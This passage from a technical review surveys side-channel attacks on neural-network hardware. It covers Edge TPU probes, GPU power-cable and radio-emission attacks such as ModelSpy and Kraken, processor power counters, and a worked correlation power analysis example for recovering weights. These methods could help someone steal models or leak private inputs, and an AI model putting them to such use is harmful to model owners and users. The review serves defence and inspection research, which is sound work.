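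More parallel units finish the work sooner, so the pattern in the trace repeats more often, eight times as fast with eight units as with one. The pattern was hard to see in a single recording, and Lomet and colleagues had to average 800 of them to make the difference clearly visible in a graph. They also trained a classifier to identify the settings from a single trace. They recorded 800 traces from each configuration, compressed each trace from about 129,000 readings to a few dozen numbers, and used four-fifths of the data for training. On the rest, the classifier identified the folding 99.7% of the time and the precision 93.7% of the time, compared with 25% and 50% for guessing. When the researchers averaged four traces, each made with different pictures, the accuracy for the two settings together rose to 99.96%.

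These results are impressive given that the FPGA's ordinary processor was running an operating system throughout, which added noise, and the attacker could not choose the inputs. But the attacker had recordings of all eight configurations and a sensor built into the same FPGA and synchronised with the accelerator's clock. Such a sensor is realistic when several customers share an FPGA in the cloud, but an inspector's meter would be outside the chip and would not be synchronised with the clock.

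The results also don't show whether an unknown network's layers can be recovered. The folding and precision describe the accelerator, and they matter to an attacker mainly as preparation, because many attacks on the network itself assume that the attacker knows how the hardware is arranged. Lomet and colleagues do show that a trace keeps some information even when layers overlap, in this case enough to pick one of eight known possibilities.

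### Recovering the inputs

An attacker who knows a network's weights may be able to use its emissions to recover the data it processes. Batina and colleagues tried this on a microcontroller in their 2018 study. The first layer multiplies each input value by many different weights, one after another, and each multiplication gives the attacker more information about the same unknown value. The researchers needed at least 20 multiplications to recover a value reliably, all from a single trace. They expected the attack to work well on networks with 40 or more neurons in the first hidden layer.

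In 2026, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reported a similar result for the Edge TPU in *Leaking at the Edge*. They first profiled the device to learn how its emissions vary with the data, then trained a generative network to reconstruct the picture being processed from the measured signal. This worked for several architectures. Such devices often handle faces or medical images, so leaking the pictures could harm users more than leaking the architecture.

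Horváth and colleagues showed on a commercial FPGA accelerator that an attacker can learn some attributes of an input without knowing anything about the network. An inspector's trace could therefore raise privacy questions even where the operator has published the model.

Pankner and colleagues consider physical attacks like these infeasible in data centers, unlike on edge devices, because outsiders cannot get near the hardware. An inspection agreement would change that by bringing outside equipment into the building. The feasibility of an attack would then depend on how close to the chips that equipment may go and what it records.

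### What makes these chips easy to read

A microcontroller runs operations one at a time in a fixed order, so each part of the trace belongs to a single neuron. The Edge TPU runs many operations at once, but it still finishes one layer before starting the next and cannot process more than one input at a time. TPUXtract's templates match because each stretch of the trace contains only one layer working on one input. If the chip were also partway through another input, the attacker would need templates for every combination of layers that could overlap.

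The probe also picks up little unrelated activity, because the Edge TPU only runs neural networks and Kurian and colleagues could search its surface for the spot with the strongest signal. They sampled the signal 1.25 billion times a second, which gave them 6,000 to 10,000 readings for a typical layer lasting 5 to 8 microseconds. Kimpson's equipment would take one or two readings in the same time.

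The networks were also comparatively simple. Horváth and colleagues list 27 studies of physical attacks on different kinds of chips. The targets were all fully connected or convolutional networks, including versions that store each weight as a single bit, and none was a transformer. The attacks also generously assume that the attacker is close to the hardware and has an identical device to practice on, and that the target has no protection against side channels.

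Most proposed defences remove one of these advantages. Batina and colleagues suggest computing the neurons of a layer in a random order, so the attacker no longer knows which part of the trace belongs to which neuron. They also suggest making activation functions run in constant time, which would remove the differences in the table of timings. Kurian and colleagues suggest inserting dummy operations between layers or running unrelated work on the chip at the same time. All of these defences reduce performance somewhat, which matters more on a two-watt chip than it might elsewhere.

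Dubey and Aysu (2025), in *Stochastic Training for Side-Channel Resilient AI*, tested a related defence on the Edge TPU. They trained a model in several interchangeable configurations and switched between them at random during inference, so that repeated runs did not produce the same signal. They measured leakage with t-scores, which indicate how strong the statistical evidence is that two sets of traces differ. These scores normally rise as an attacker collects more traces. With the defence, they rose more slowly over 20,000 traces, so an attacker would need more traces to reach the same confidence. The defence would be less effective against an attack like TPUXtract, which needs only one trace of the target, unless the configurations also differ enough to keep that trace from matching the attack's templates.

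## Experiments on GPU supply cables and radio emissions

Using a near-field probe on a large GPU usually requires removing the heatsink. The GPU's power cable is much easier to reach, and an antenna can pick up the GPU's radio emissions without touching anything. Researchers have used both methods to recover neural network architectures from desktop GPUs.

### A three-dollar sensor on the power cable

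In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second. Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp used a very similar method for verification, though their equipment sampled about four times as fast.

The attacker in this study owns a GPU of the same model for profiling and can give the target network inputs of known dimensions. They do not need to know the input values or see the network's answers.

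A GPU runs a network as a series of steps, such as a convolution followed by an activation function. It finishes each step and idles briefly before starting the next, so the current drops sharply between steps. These drops are clear only if each step lasts long enough for the current to settle. Maia and colleagues therefore had the GPU process many pictures at once, typically 64 to 96 for networks that classify full-size photographs. Larger batches strengthen the signal until they occupy all of the GPU's cores, and beyond that they only make each step longer.

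The attack first works out the sequence of steps. A neural network assigns each reading to a type of step, based on a window of 128 readings (2.7 milliseconds) that includes readings before and after it. A few simple rules then clean up the result, for example by deleting any activation function that lasts longer than the convolution before it.

Other neural networks then estimate each layer's settings, with a separate network for each combination of layer type and setting. Each network uses the duration and shape of the layer's segment of the trace and of the next segment. The next segment helps because the work in an activation or pooling step is roughly proportional to the amount of data the layer passes on.

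These estimates often contradict each other, since each layer's output has to fit the next layer's input. For a convolution, the width of the output map also has to satisfy

output = (input + 2 × padding − kernel width) / stride + 1

rounded down to a whole number. (This leaves out a rarely used setting called dilation.) Maia and colleagues use an integer program, a type of optimisation that only allows whole numbers, to find the settings that satisfy all of these rules while changing the estimates as little as possible. Squaring each change before adding them up makes one large change cost more than several small ones.

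For example, suppose the input picture is 32 pixels wide, and the first layer's estimates are a kernel width of 3, a padding of 1, a stride of 1 and an output width of 31, while the next layer's estimated input width is 33. The program restricts kernel widths to odd numbers, so with a stride of 1 the output width must be even, which rules out both 31 and 33. The smallest correction is to set both widths to 32, which fits the formula without changing the kernel or the padding.

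### How accurate the cable attack was

Maia and colleagues trained the attack on 500 networks, including random designs and variants of VGG and ResNet. They tested it on separate networks with up to 514 steps, including ResNet-101. On an Nvidia Titan V, the attack labelled 96.8% of the readings correctly.

Convolutions account for about three-quarters of those readings, and the attack correctly labelled 99.6% of the convolution readings. It did much worse on some of the short steps, correctly labelling only 56% of the readings taken during tanh and 51% of those taken during sigmoid.

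The sequence of steps matters more to someone copying an architecture. The attack recovered it perfectly for 40 of 64 test networks. Across all 64, correcting the recovered sequence took edits equal to 11.8% of the network's steps on average, by the same kind of measure that Hu and colleagues used for DeepSniffer. Since 40 networks needed no edits, the other 24 must have averaged about 31%, so the attack tended either to recover the whole sequence or to make many mistakes.

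For the settings of convolutional layers, Maia and colleagues report precision, which is the share of estimates that were correct:

| Setting | Precision |
|---|---|
| Kernel size | 97.1% |
| Stride | 97.6% |
| Padding | 96.5% |
| Size of incoming maps | 96.8% |
| Size of outgoing maps | 96.5% |

They give no separate figure for the number of kernels in a layer, which is also part of the architecture.

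Maia and colleagues also trained the reconstructed networks from scratch and compared them with the originals. The copy of ResNet-101 classified 91.9% of small test pictures correctly, compared with 91.6% for the original. This shows that the copies were useful, but not that they were identical to the originals. The copies of AlexNet scored about 85% and the original scored 82%, so the copies probably differed from it.

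The attack can work on a different GPU from the one used for profiling. When Maia and colleagues trained it on one GTX 1080 and tested it on another in a different computer, it labelled 94.5% of readings correctly. Accuracy was lower on GPU models missing from the training data, ranging from 61% for an older card, the GTX 960, to 94% for a GTX 1080 when the training data included similar cards from other manufacturers. The researchers kept the software versions the same because an update can change the signal.

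### What the cable signal leaves out

The current shows which steps the GPU runs but not which steps use the results of others. Kurian and colleagues had the same problem with the Edge TPU. Maia and colleagues assume that data passes straight from one layer to the next, and they say their method does not handle networks with complicated branches. They also defeated their own attack by adding steps whose results the network never used. The classifier labelled these steps correctly, but the recovered architecture was wrong because it included them.

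Running other work on the same GPU also helps to hide the network. Light background work made little difference, but the attack's accuracy fell noticeably once that work used about 35% of the GPU's capacity, and dropped below half at 45% to 50%. Another defence is to process one picture at a time, so that the current never settles. Both defences make it harder for an operator to use expensive hardware efficiently.

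An inspector could also limit what the trace reveals by sampling more slowly. Maia and colleagues say that rates below 47,000 readings a second would make it hard to capture short events, such as activation functions and small matrix multiplications. Longer steps would presumably still be visible.

### Why a GPU's memory emits a useful signal

Far-field attacks rely instead on the GPU's memory clock, whose regular switching produces radio waves at specific frequencies. In *Graphics Peeping Unit*, a 2022 study of six AMD and Nvidia desktop cards, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues found that the memory clock's emissions were strong, while those from the clock of the GPU's cores were hard to find.

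Manufacturers have to keep emissions at any one frequency below legal limits, so they vary the clock's frequency slightly. This technique, called spread-spectrum clocking, distributes the signal's energy over several megahertz. The signal is weaker at each frequency, but a receiver can still recover it by adding up the energy across that range.

Zhan and colleagues could detect the emissions of some cards from six metres away, which was as far as their office allowed. A plaster wall reduced the signal's power by at most about a quarter. A concrete wall reduced it by up to 86%, which still left enough for an attack. An all-metal computer case shortened the range in some directions.

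A GPU switches between memory clock speeds as its workload changes, so its emission at a given frequency appears and disappears. Zhan and colleagues used this pattern to identify which of 50 popular websites someone was opening, but they did not study neural networks.

This pattern is less useful for a neural network, because the GPU switches to a high clock speed when the network starts and stays there. However, the strength of the emission also varies as the GPU reads and writes its memory, just as an AM radio station varies the strength of a fixed-frequency wave, the carrier, to follow the sound. In a GPU, the memory clock provides the carrier.

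### Recognising layers from two metres away

In *CLAIRVOYANCE*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues used this effect in 2022 to study neural networks running on an Nvidia RTX 2080. They placed an antenna two metres away and tuned it to 1,700 megahertz, one-eighth of the memory's data rate. They repeated the measurements through a drywall partition 16 centimetres thick.

The researchers first recorded how the clock frequency varies on a GPU of the same type, then reversed that variation in the target's signal. This brought the signal's energy back into a narrow band, so a filter could remove most of the noise without losing details of the layers.

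Liang and colleagues then identified the layers of two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, by eye. A convolution's signal began with strong oscillations, continued as an arc and ended with a gap, whereas a fully connected layer's signal was more even. Activation functions and pooling were usually too short to recognise, but they could often infer pooling from the next convolution, which took less time because its input was smaller.

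They estimated a layer's settings from the length of its segment. They had measured 20 combinations of kernel size, stride and number of kernels for each of two input sizes. These are the average lengths, in readings, for layers with 3-by-3 kernels and 64 incoming maps:

| Kernels | 224 × 224 input, stride 1 | 224 × 224 input, stride 2 | 96 × 96 input, stride 1 | 96 × 96 input, stride 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
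| 32 | 14,192 | 9,658 | 3,564 | 1,470 |
| 64 | 27,479 | 10,047 | 5,411 | 12,316 |
| 128 | 52,760 | 17,853 | 10,697 | 16,708 |
| 256 | 103,770 | 35,178 | 20,128 | 18,495 |
| 512 | 164,091 | 67,564 | 39,326 | 23,815 |

With the larger input and a stride of 1, doubling the number of kernels roughly doubles the length in most cases, as expected from the number of multiplications. With the smaller input and 64 kernels, the layer takes more than twice as long at a stride of 2 as at a stride of 1, although it needs only a quarter as many multiplications. The GPU's software may have chosen a different way of computing the convolution. The attacker therefore can't simply calculate the lengths and has to measure each combination on similar hardware.

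Some combinations have overlapping lengths. For these, Liang and colleagues suggest recording several runs and choosing the likeliest settings.

The researchers describe their results as preliminary and give no overall accuracy. They also knew which networks they were running, which may have made the layers easier to recognise. The study supports the claim that the signal contains information about layers more strongly than the claim that an attacker could reconstruct an unknown network.

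### ModelSpy

In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, a 2026 conference paper, Xiao, Feng and colleagues automated the reconstruction and tested it on networks that were not in the training data. Their attack, ModelSpy, assumes no knowledge of the network, its input dimensions or its batch size, although the training and test data used the same five input sizes and the same range of batch sizes. The attack works better when the attacker has profiled the same model of GPU as the target's.

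Xiao and colleagues describe the received signal as a product:

s_EM(t) = s_carrier(t) × s_DNN(t)

Here s_carrier is the steady emission from hardware such as the memory clock and voltage regulators, and s_DNN is the activity the neural network causes, mainly memory reads and writes. Both spread over a wide range of frequencies. The GPUs' memory clocks ran above 6 gigahertz, beyond the receiver's range, but the researchers could detect the same network anywhere from 5 to 6 gigahertz. They chose 5 gigahertz to avoid most Wi-Fi traffic.

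The receiver took 8 million readings a second. Software then removed spikes and averaged the readings in groups of 800, which left 10,000 a second. An average run lasted 0.12 seconds, so the whole architecture had to be inferred from about 1,200 readings.

A single neural network reconstructs the architecture from these readings in three stages:

- It summarises the whole trace, so that each moment can be interpreted in the context of the rest of the run.
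- It labels each time step with a layer type, such as convolution, transformer or pooling.
- It estimates the settings at every time step and takes the most common value within each layer.

Training a network like this requires a lot of labelled recordings, and collecting them with an antenna is slow, so Xiao and colleagues used Nvidia's profiling software to record memory traffic inside their own GPUs. The software also records which layer is running, so it can label the data automatically. They trained the attack on traffic from 2,300 architectures, then adjusted it with radio recordings of only 260 more. Leaving out the memory traffic lowered the accuracy of the layer labels from 97.6% to 92.5%. An attacker can therefore do most of the profiling without an antenna, but still needs a suitable GPU.

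### What ModelSpy's 97.6% measures

The test covered 260 other architectures on five consumer GPUs from Nvidia's RTX 30 and 40 series, with the antenna normally a metre away. The architectures had 2 to 152 layers and included random designs and variants of AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and BERT, an early transformer for text. The batches contained 64 to 784 inputs.

The 97.6% is the share of time steps that ModelSpy labelled with the correct layer type, not the share of layers it found. Suppose a network alternates between convolutions that last 5 milliseconds and activation functions that last 0.1 milliseconds. At 10,000 readings a second, each convolution takes up 50 time steps and each activation function takes up one. An attack that missed every activation function would still label 98% of the time steps correctly, despite missing half of the layers.

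Xiao and colleagues also report that the number of edits needed to correct the recovered sequences averaged 14% of the true length. It was 4.6% for variants of AlexNet, 7.9% for VGG and 9.3% for BERT, but rose to 15% for ResNet-50 and 20% for ResNet-101. ModelSpy thus recovers most of a deep network's layers, but with many errors.

It estimated 94.0% of the layers' settings correctly. Accuracy was at least 89.6% for transformer settings, which included the width and the number of parallel attention calculations. Accuracy was lower for fully connected layers (84.2%) and for LSTMs (78.3%), an older type of network that processes sequences using many brief operations.

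For comparison, Xiao and colleagues trained Maia and colleagues' method on the same radio recordings. It labelled 87.1% of the time steps correctly, and the sequences it predicted needed edits equal to 49% of their true length. These figures don't measure how well the method works on a power cable, where the signal is much cleaner.

### Distance, walls and unfamiliar hardware

Xiao and colleagues tested the attack's range on one GPU, an RTX 3060 Ti, with 100 architectures. At five metres, ModelSpy correctly labelled about 87% of the time steps and correctly estimated about 82% of the settings. At seven metres, label accuracy fell to 42%. The researchers put the working range at six metres, but report that the attack worked from more than ten metres in a preliminary test with a dish antenna.

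Walls had little effect on accuracy. The labels were 97.1% accurate with nothing in the way and at least 96% accurate through wood, glass or concrete. The accuracy of the settings fell from 88.4% to 85.7% behind concrete. A busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the GPU reduced the labels' accuracy more, by 8.7 percentage points.

The attack lost more accuracy on unfamiliar hardware and software. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on one GPU and tested it on another from a different generation, it labelled only 70.5% of the time steps correctly on average. An attack trained on networks running in the PyTorch software library achieved 66.9% when the target used TensorFlow, another library. Training on both libraries raised this to 95.0%. An operator with custom software might therefore be better protected, but only until the attacker could profile that software.

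ModelSpy also performs poorly on settings missing from its training data, such as even-width kernels. The paper includes traces labelled Llama and ChatGPT to argue that the attack could extend to large language models, but Xiao and colleagues did not reconstruct either architecture. Their evidence for transformers comes from BERT variants and random designs that fit on a single consumer card.

### Kraken and a language model at one metre

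In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) studied emissions from an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end desktop graphics card, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a modern language model with about a billion parameters. They placed the antenna 25 centimetres from the chip, then 100 centimetres away with a sheet of glass in between.

Their main interest was the weights. They therefore tuned the antenna to the clock of the GPU's cores, at 2,565 megahertz, instead of the memory clock. The signal is weaker, but they expected it to depend more on the values that the GPU multiplies. (The study also recovers weights from a smaller GPU with a near-field probe.)

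Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already identified the architecture. In their scenario, a developer takes a published model and trains a small set of additional weights for a particular task, so only those weights are secret. The study therefore doesn't show that a far-field attacker can recover a language model's architecture.

Horvath and colleagues could count the generated tokens because each one appeared in the trace as a separate pass through the model. The first pass took longer than the rest. Larger batches lengthened the passes, though not in proportion to the batch size. An observer could use such a trace to estimate how much text a model was producing, which might help check a declared workload.

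The results for weights were much more limited. Statistical tests showed that changing a single weight changed the signal slightly. Horvath and colleagues then tried to recover one weight from each of three attention matrices from 100 centimetres away, assuming the attacker already knew the seven weights before it. This left 5,106 possible values for each weight. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. The researchers say exploiting the leakage is not yet practical.

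### Training, batches and several GPUs

All four studies of neural networks recorded inference, not training. Maia and colleagues did not test their method on training, but they think it could work if the attacker isolated the forward passes. The attacker could then combine the results of many passes, which might give a more accurate architecture than a single run.

Large batches were common in these experiments. Maia and colleagues needed them for a clear signal, Xiao and colleagues used at least 64 inputs at a time, and Horvath and colleagues used batches of 32 and 128. Liang and colleagues found that a single image could be enough if it was at least 96 by 96 pixels. Data center operators also tend to use large batches, because these make better use of the hardware, so an inspector's trace would often record large batches too.

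None of the studies reconstructed a network split across several GPUs. Maia and colleagues recorded one GPU in a computer with several, and found no interference as long as the power cables were more than 7 millimetres apart. Radio signals are harder to separate. Zhan and colleagues could distinguish two similar GPUs because their clocks differed slightly, but they were tracking when the memory changed speed, not the layers of a network. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas but leave this to future work.

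The GPUs were also all desktop models, and none of these studies shows whether the in-package memory (HBM) of current data-center accelerators emits a similar signal. Maia and colleagues' attack depends less on the type of memory, since it only needs the current in the supply cable.

| Study | GPU | Place of measurement | Readings per second | Networks | Prior knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
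| Maia and colleagues | Titan V, GTX 1080 and other desktop cards | Power cable, within millimetres | 47,000 | Image networks up to ResNet-101, LSTMs, random designs | GPU model, software, input dimensions; batch size for layer settings | 96.8% of readings labelled correctly; 40 of 64 layer sequences exact |
| Liang and colleagues | RTX 2080 | Antenna at 2 m, with and without a wall | Not given | VGG16, ResNet18 | GPU model, common input sizes and layer settings | Main layers identified by eye; no overall accuracy |
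| Xiao and colleagues | Five RTX 30 and 40 series cards | Antenna, usually at 1 m; range of 6 m | 8 million, reduced to 10,000 | Variants of AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and BERT; random designs | GPU model and software for best results; layer types and settings covered in training | 97.6% of time steps and 94.0% of settings correct; sequences needed 14% edits |
| Horvath and colleagues | RTX 4090 | Antenna at 25 cm, and at 100 cm through glass | 4 million | Llama 3.2 1B | Full architecture; seven neighbouring weights in the weight test | Generated tokens countable; one of three target weights ranked first; architecture not attempted |

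## Experiments with the power counters built into processors

Processors measure their own power so that software can keep them within safe limits. Anyone with access to these built-in counters can read them without extra equipment. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) gives this as a main reason software-based attacks have become so common. An operator might offer an inspector these readings instead of readings from an outside meter, partly because the counters update slowly and so seem unlikely to reveal much.

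Most of the studies use one of two counters. Intel's processors have RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), which keeps running totals of the energy used by the processor's cores and by main memory. Nvidia's GPUs report their power and temperature through a program called nvidia-smi.

### Reconstructing networks from Intel's energy counter

Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *DeepTheft*, read RAPL 1,000 times a second while an Intel Xeon processor classified batches of 64 to 256 pictures. They assumed an attacker who rents space on the cloud server that runs the target network. Linux had already stopped ordinary users from reading RAPL because of an earlier attack, but Gao and colleagues found that programs in Docker containers, which separate customers' software on a shared machine, could still read it. They reported this to Docker in July 2023.

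As in Maia and colleagues' attack on GPU power cables, a neural network first labels every reading with a layer type. One convolution can fill more than half of a trace, while a fully connected layer may take up only one or two readings. A network trained only to label as many readings correctly as possible would tend to miss the short layers. Gao and colleagues therefore added a penalty that gives every layer equal weight, however long it lasts.

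Other neural networks then estimate each layer's settings. The number of kernels is difficult to estimate directly because it has so many possible values. However, the length of a convolution's segment is roughly proportional to the number of multiplications, M, which is

M = B × C_in × K² × C_out × H × W

B is the number of pictures in the batch, C_in is the number of incoming maps, K is the kernel width, C_out is the number of kernels, and H and W are the height and width of the output maps. The attack estimates M, the total number of multiplications, from the trace and solves for C_out. For example, with a batch of 64 pictures, 64 incoming maps, 3-by-3 kernels and output maps of 56 by 56, each kernel needs about 116 million multiplications. An estimate of 15.5 billion in total therefore implies 134 kernels, which the attack rounds to the nearest power of two, 128.

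Gao and colleagues trained the attack on 10,000 architectures and tested it on 1,152 others, including many random designs and variants of VGG and ResNet with up to 152 layers. On average, correcting a recovered layer sequence took edits equal to 0.25% of its length. The attack estimated 98.9% of the kernel counts correctly and did even better on the other settings. It needed only one trace of each target.

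DeepTheft can thus reconstruct designs it has not seen before, but only using a fixed set of layer settings. Kernels must be 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide, strides must be 1 or 2, and the number of kernels must be a power of two. A layer with 384 kernels would be reconstructed with 512 even if the estimate of M were perfect. The accuracy figures also do not cover identifying which earlier layer each shortcut comes from. Gao and colleagues used the same computer for profiling and testing, so they did not show how well the attack transfers to another machine.

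Blocking access to RAPL might not be enough to stop the attack. Gao and colleagues repeated it using the processor's clock frequency instead, which an ordinary user could read 1,000 times a second. Correcting the recovered sequences took edits equal to about 1% of their length. They also call DeepTheft a stepping stone to stealing weights, although *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) describes full recovery of exact weights under realistic conditions as an open challenge.

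### Why 1,000 readings a second were enough

The average layer in Gao and colleagues' data lasted about one second, or 1,024 readings. Ordinary processors run neural networks slowly, and the large batches made each layer last longer. At the same sampling rate, an attacker would get far fewer readings per layer from Kurian and colleagues' Edge TPU, where layers last only microseconds.

GPUs are also much faster. In Xiao and colleagues' radio experiments, running the whole network took 0.12 seconds on average. A counter that updates 1,000 times a second would give 120 readings per run, fewer than one per layer for a network as deep as ResNet-152. DeepTheft's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a counter of the same speed would reveal a GPU's network. An operator deciding whether a counter is slow enough to share should consider the number of readings per layer, which changes with the hardware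 and the batch size.

### Recognising networks from GPU readings

Studies of GPU counters have mostly tried the easier task of picking the target from a list of known networks. In *Deep Neural Exposure*, Arefin and Serwadda (2021) ran ten well-known image networks on an Nvidia RTX 2060 and logged its power sensors 100 times a second with a program called GPU-Z. They then trained a classifier on summary statistics of the readings, such as the variance. At best, the classifier chose the right network 83% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

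In a later study, Arefin and Serwadda (2024), in *Dissecting the Origins of the Power Side-Channel in Deep Neural Networks*, used nvidia-smi on six GPUs, four of them data-center cards that they accessed remotely. They again took 100 readings a second, and the classifier had to choose among 11 types of image network. The ranges below cover three classification methods and two sets of pictures:

| GPU | Access | Accuracy |
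|---|---|---|
| GTX 1070 Ti | Local | 94–95% |
| RTX 2060 Super | Local | 70–73% |
| Quadro RTX 4000 | Remote | 64–70% |
| Quadro RTX 5000 | Remote | 65–78% |
| Tesla V100 | Remote | 84–87% |
| A40 | Remote | 63–70% |

Guessing would be right about 9% of the time, so the readings were informative on every card. On the GTX 1070 Ti, the classifier also identified the exact network out of 35 about 86% of the time. Arefin and Serwadda lowered the accuracy towards the level of guessing by running random matrix multiplications in the background, but this used more power.

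*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to transformers. The researchers read the power and temperature of an Nvidia A40 through nvidia-smi only seven times a second. Each recording lasted 120 seconds while the GPU ran the same model repeatedly, so its about 840 power readings were spread over many runs. At this sampling rate, the trace mainly shows the model's average power draw and how quickly it heats the GPU.

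Chaudhuri and colleagues made 100 recordings of each model, using 80 to train a classifier and 20 to test it. They started with nine transformers of their own, which had 6 to 48 layers and 8 to 32 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation). The classifier always identified the number of heads. It then identified the number of layers perfectly among models with 8 or 32 heads, and 96.25% of the time among the four models with 16.

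They also tested eight published language models from four families. The classifier named the right family 89% of the time on average, but four of the eight models belonged to one family, T5, so always answering "T5" would have been right half the time. Once the family was known, the classifier distinguished the four T5 models, which have 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads, without error. For eight published vision models, it named the right family 84.75% of the time on average.

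Chaudhuri and colleagues describe this last result as identifying the number of heads. But the T5 models with more heads are also larger overall, so the classifier might have distinguished the models by how heavily they loaded the GPU. It would not necessarily identify the number of heads correctly in a new model. All the test recordings, including those of the nine custom transformers, came from models that were also in the training data.

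The attack is still practical in some ways. Several customers can share one GPU, and Chaudhuri and colleagues note that each can read the power of the whole chip. The classifier also identified the model's family 89.25% of the time on average when large matrix multiplications ran alongside the model. When the researchers reported the problem, Nvidia replied that operators should turn telemetry off for sensitive uses, including confidential computing. An operator who follows this advice may have no built-in readings to offer an inspector.

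### Identifying a network and reconstructing one

Identifying a network means choosing it, or its family, from a list, while reconstructing one means working out its layers and their settings without having the complete design on a list. Identification can give as detailed an answer as reconstruction because the listed design already contains the details.

Suppose an inspector knows that an operator is running one of 32 published networks, all equally likely. Identifying the network from the trace takes only five bits of information, or the answers to five yes-or-no questions, because 2⁵ = 32. The number of layers doesn't matter, because once the inspector has identified the network, they can look up every layer in its published description.

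Even a perfect answer provides less information if the candidates are not equally likely. With four families of equal size, naming the family would provide two bits. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' set of language models, half were T5, a quarter came from Meta and the other two families had one model each, so naming the family provided only 1.75 bits on average.

Reconstructing a network requires much more information than choosing it from a list. In DeepTheft, a convolution can have any of four kernel widths and two strides. If it can also have any of eight kernel counts, from 16 to 2,048, there are 64 possible layers. If all 64 are equally likely, recovering one layer takes six bits, while choosing among 32 equally likely complete networks takes five. Ten such layers would take 60 bits. Designers choose some combinations much more often than others, so the true figure would be lower.

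A classifier trained on a fixed list of networks will name one of them even when the target is not on the list. In a 2021 study, Arefin and Serwadda trained a classifier on one network from each of seven families, then tested it on 32 variants it had not seen. It assigned at most 41% of them to the right family, compared with about 14% expected from random guessing and 83% accuracy for networks on the list. The answer might still hint at which known family an unpublished design resembles.

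Some attacks combine the two tasks. Sanjaya and colleagues describe one called gamma-Knife, which uses RAPL to identify a network's family and then searches for the specific architecture. Another, DeepPeep, uses nvidia-smi to recognise the building blocks of compact image networks from how power changes with the batch size. This can reveal part of a new design if its developers used familiar blocks.

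### What averaging hides and repeated runs can restore

A counter reports the energy used over an interval, or the average power, so an event much shorter than the interval barely changes the reading. Suppose a GPU draws 200 watts during convolutions and 100 watts during an activation function that lasts 0.05 milliseconds. A counter that averages over one millisecond would show 195 watts for the interval containing the activation function. A counter that updates 20 times a second averages over 50 milliseconds and would show 199.9 watts. Ordinary variation in power would probably hide that difference of a tenth of a watt.

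Even when a dip is visible, one reading can't show how long the step lasted or how much power it drew, because a step that lasts 0.1 milliseconds at 150 watts would produce the same 195-watt reading. The effect on short layers appears in Gao and colleagues' results. DeepTheft correctly labelled 99.4% of the readings during convolutions, but only 94.4% during fully connected layers and 92.9% during average pooling, which takes the mean of each block.

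Reading a counter more often than it updates only produces repeated values. Arefin and Serwadda took up to 1,000 readings a second from nvidia-smi when they studied single layers, but many of those would have been repeats if GPU telemetry updates as slowly as Gargiulo and Kulp report. The values can also be unreliable. Yang et al. (2023) found that nvidia-smi reported anything from 80 to 200 watts for the same GPU routine.

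Repeated runs can restore some of the lost detail. Suppose a counter keeps a running total of energy and updates 10 milliseconds after the start of one run and 10.05 milliseconds after the start of another. If the runs are identical, the difference between the two totals is the energy used in those 0.05 milliseconds, which would be 10 millijoules during a convolution and 5 during the activation function. With enough runs, the updates fall at many different points, and the observer can piece together a much finer trace than any single run provides.

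This takes many runs because each reading contains some random error. If the error is typically 20 millijoules, it would hide a difference of 5 millijoules. Averaging 400 readings taken at the same point in each run would reduce the error to 1 millijoule, since random error falls with the square root of the number of readings.

The observer must also know when each run started, with an error smaller than the length of the step of interest, and the runs must have nearly the same timing. If a run lasts an exact multiple of the counter's interval, the updates fall at the same points in every run, so further runs add no new points. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Chaudhuri and colleagues tried to recover short layers this way. Training might suit the method better than their inference experiments did, because it repeats the same step many times.

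## Recovering weights in the laboratory and in simulation

Repeated runs matter even more for recovering a network's weights, because a single weight changes the power draw only slightly. The attacker runs the network on different inputs, records one trace per run, and compares the traces using correlation power analysis.

### Correlation power analysis with one unknown weight

A chip calculates a neuron's sum by adding one product at a time to a running total. It keeps the total in a register, which stores a number as a row of bits. When a new total overwrites the old one, some bits flip, and each flip uses a little energy. Correlation power analysis often assumes that power rises in proportion to the number of flips, known as the Hamming distance.

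Suppose a register holds a running total of 3, and the chip is about to add the product of an input and an unknown weight. The attacker knows the total and the inputs, and also knows that the weight is a whole number from 1 to 5. If the weight is 5 and the input is 1, the total changes from 3 (00011 in binary) to 8 (01000), which flips three bits. The attacker repeats this calculation for every guess and every input, then measures the power of each run:

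| Input | Flips if weight is 1 | Flips if 2 | Flips if 3 | Flips if 4 | Flips if 5 | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 20.0 |
| Correlation with measured power | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.36 | 0.45 | 0.99 | |

The bottom row comes from the standard formula for correlation:

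r = Σ(h − h̄)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here h is the predicted number of flips, p is the measured power, and h̄ and p̄ are their averages over the five runs. The result is 1 if h and p rise and fall exactly in proportion. A weight of 5 gives the result closest to 1, so the attacker picks it. The attacker doesn't need to know how much energy a flip uses or how much power the rest of the chip draws, as long as these stay the same from run to run.

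The attacker can now calculate the new running total and move on to the next weight, and eventually to the next layer. To do this, the attacker must know the architecture in advance.

Real attacks are harder because there are more guesses and much more noise, a lot of it from other calculations that the chip does at the same time. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) simulated a group of parallel multipliers, each with its own weight. They compared the variation in one multiplier's power with the variation in the combined power of all the others, ignoring every other source of noise. This signal-to-noise ratio approached zero with more than 16 multipliers.

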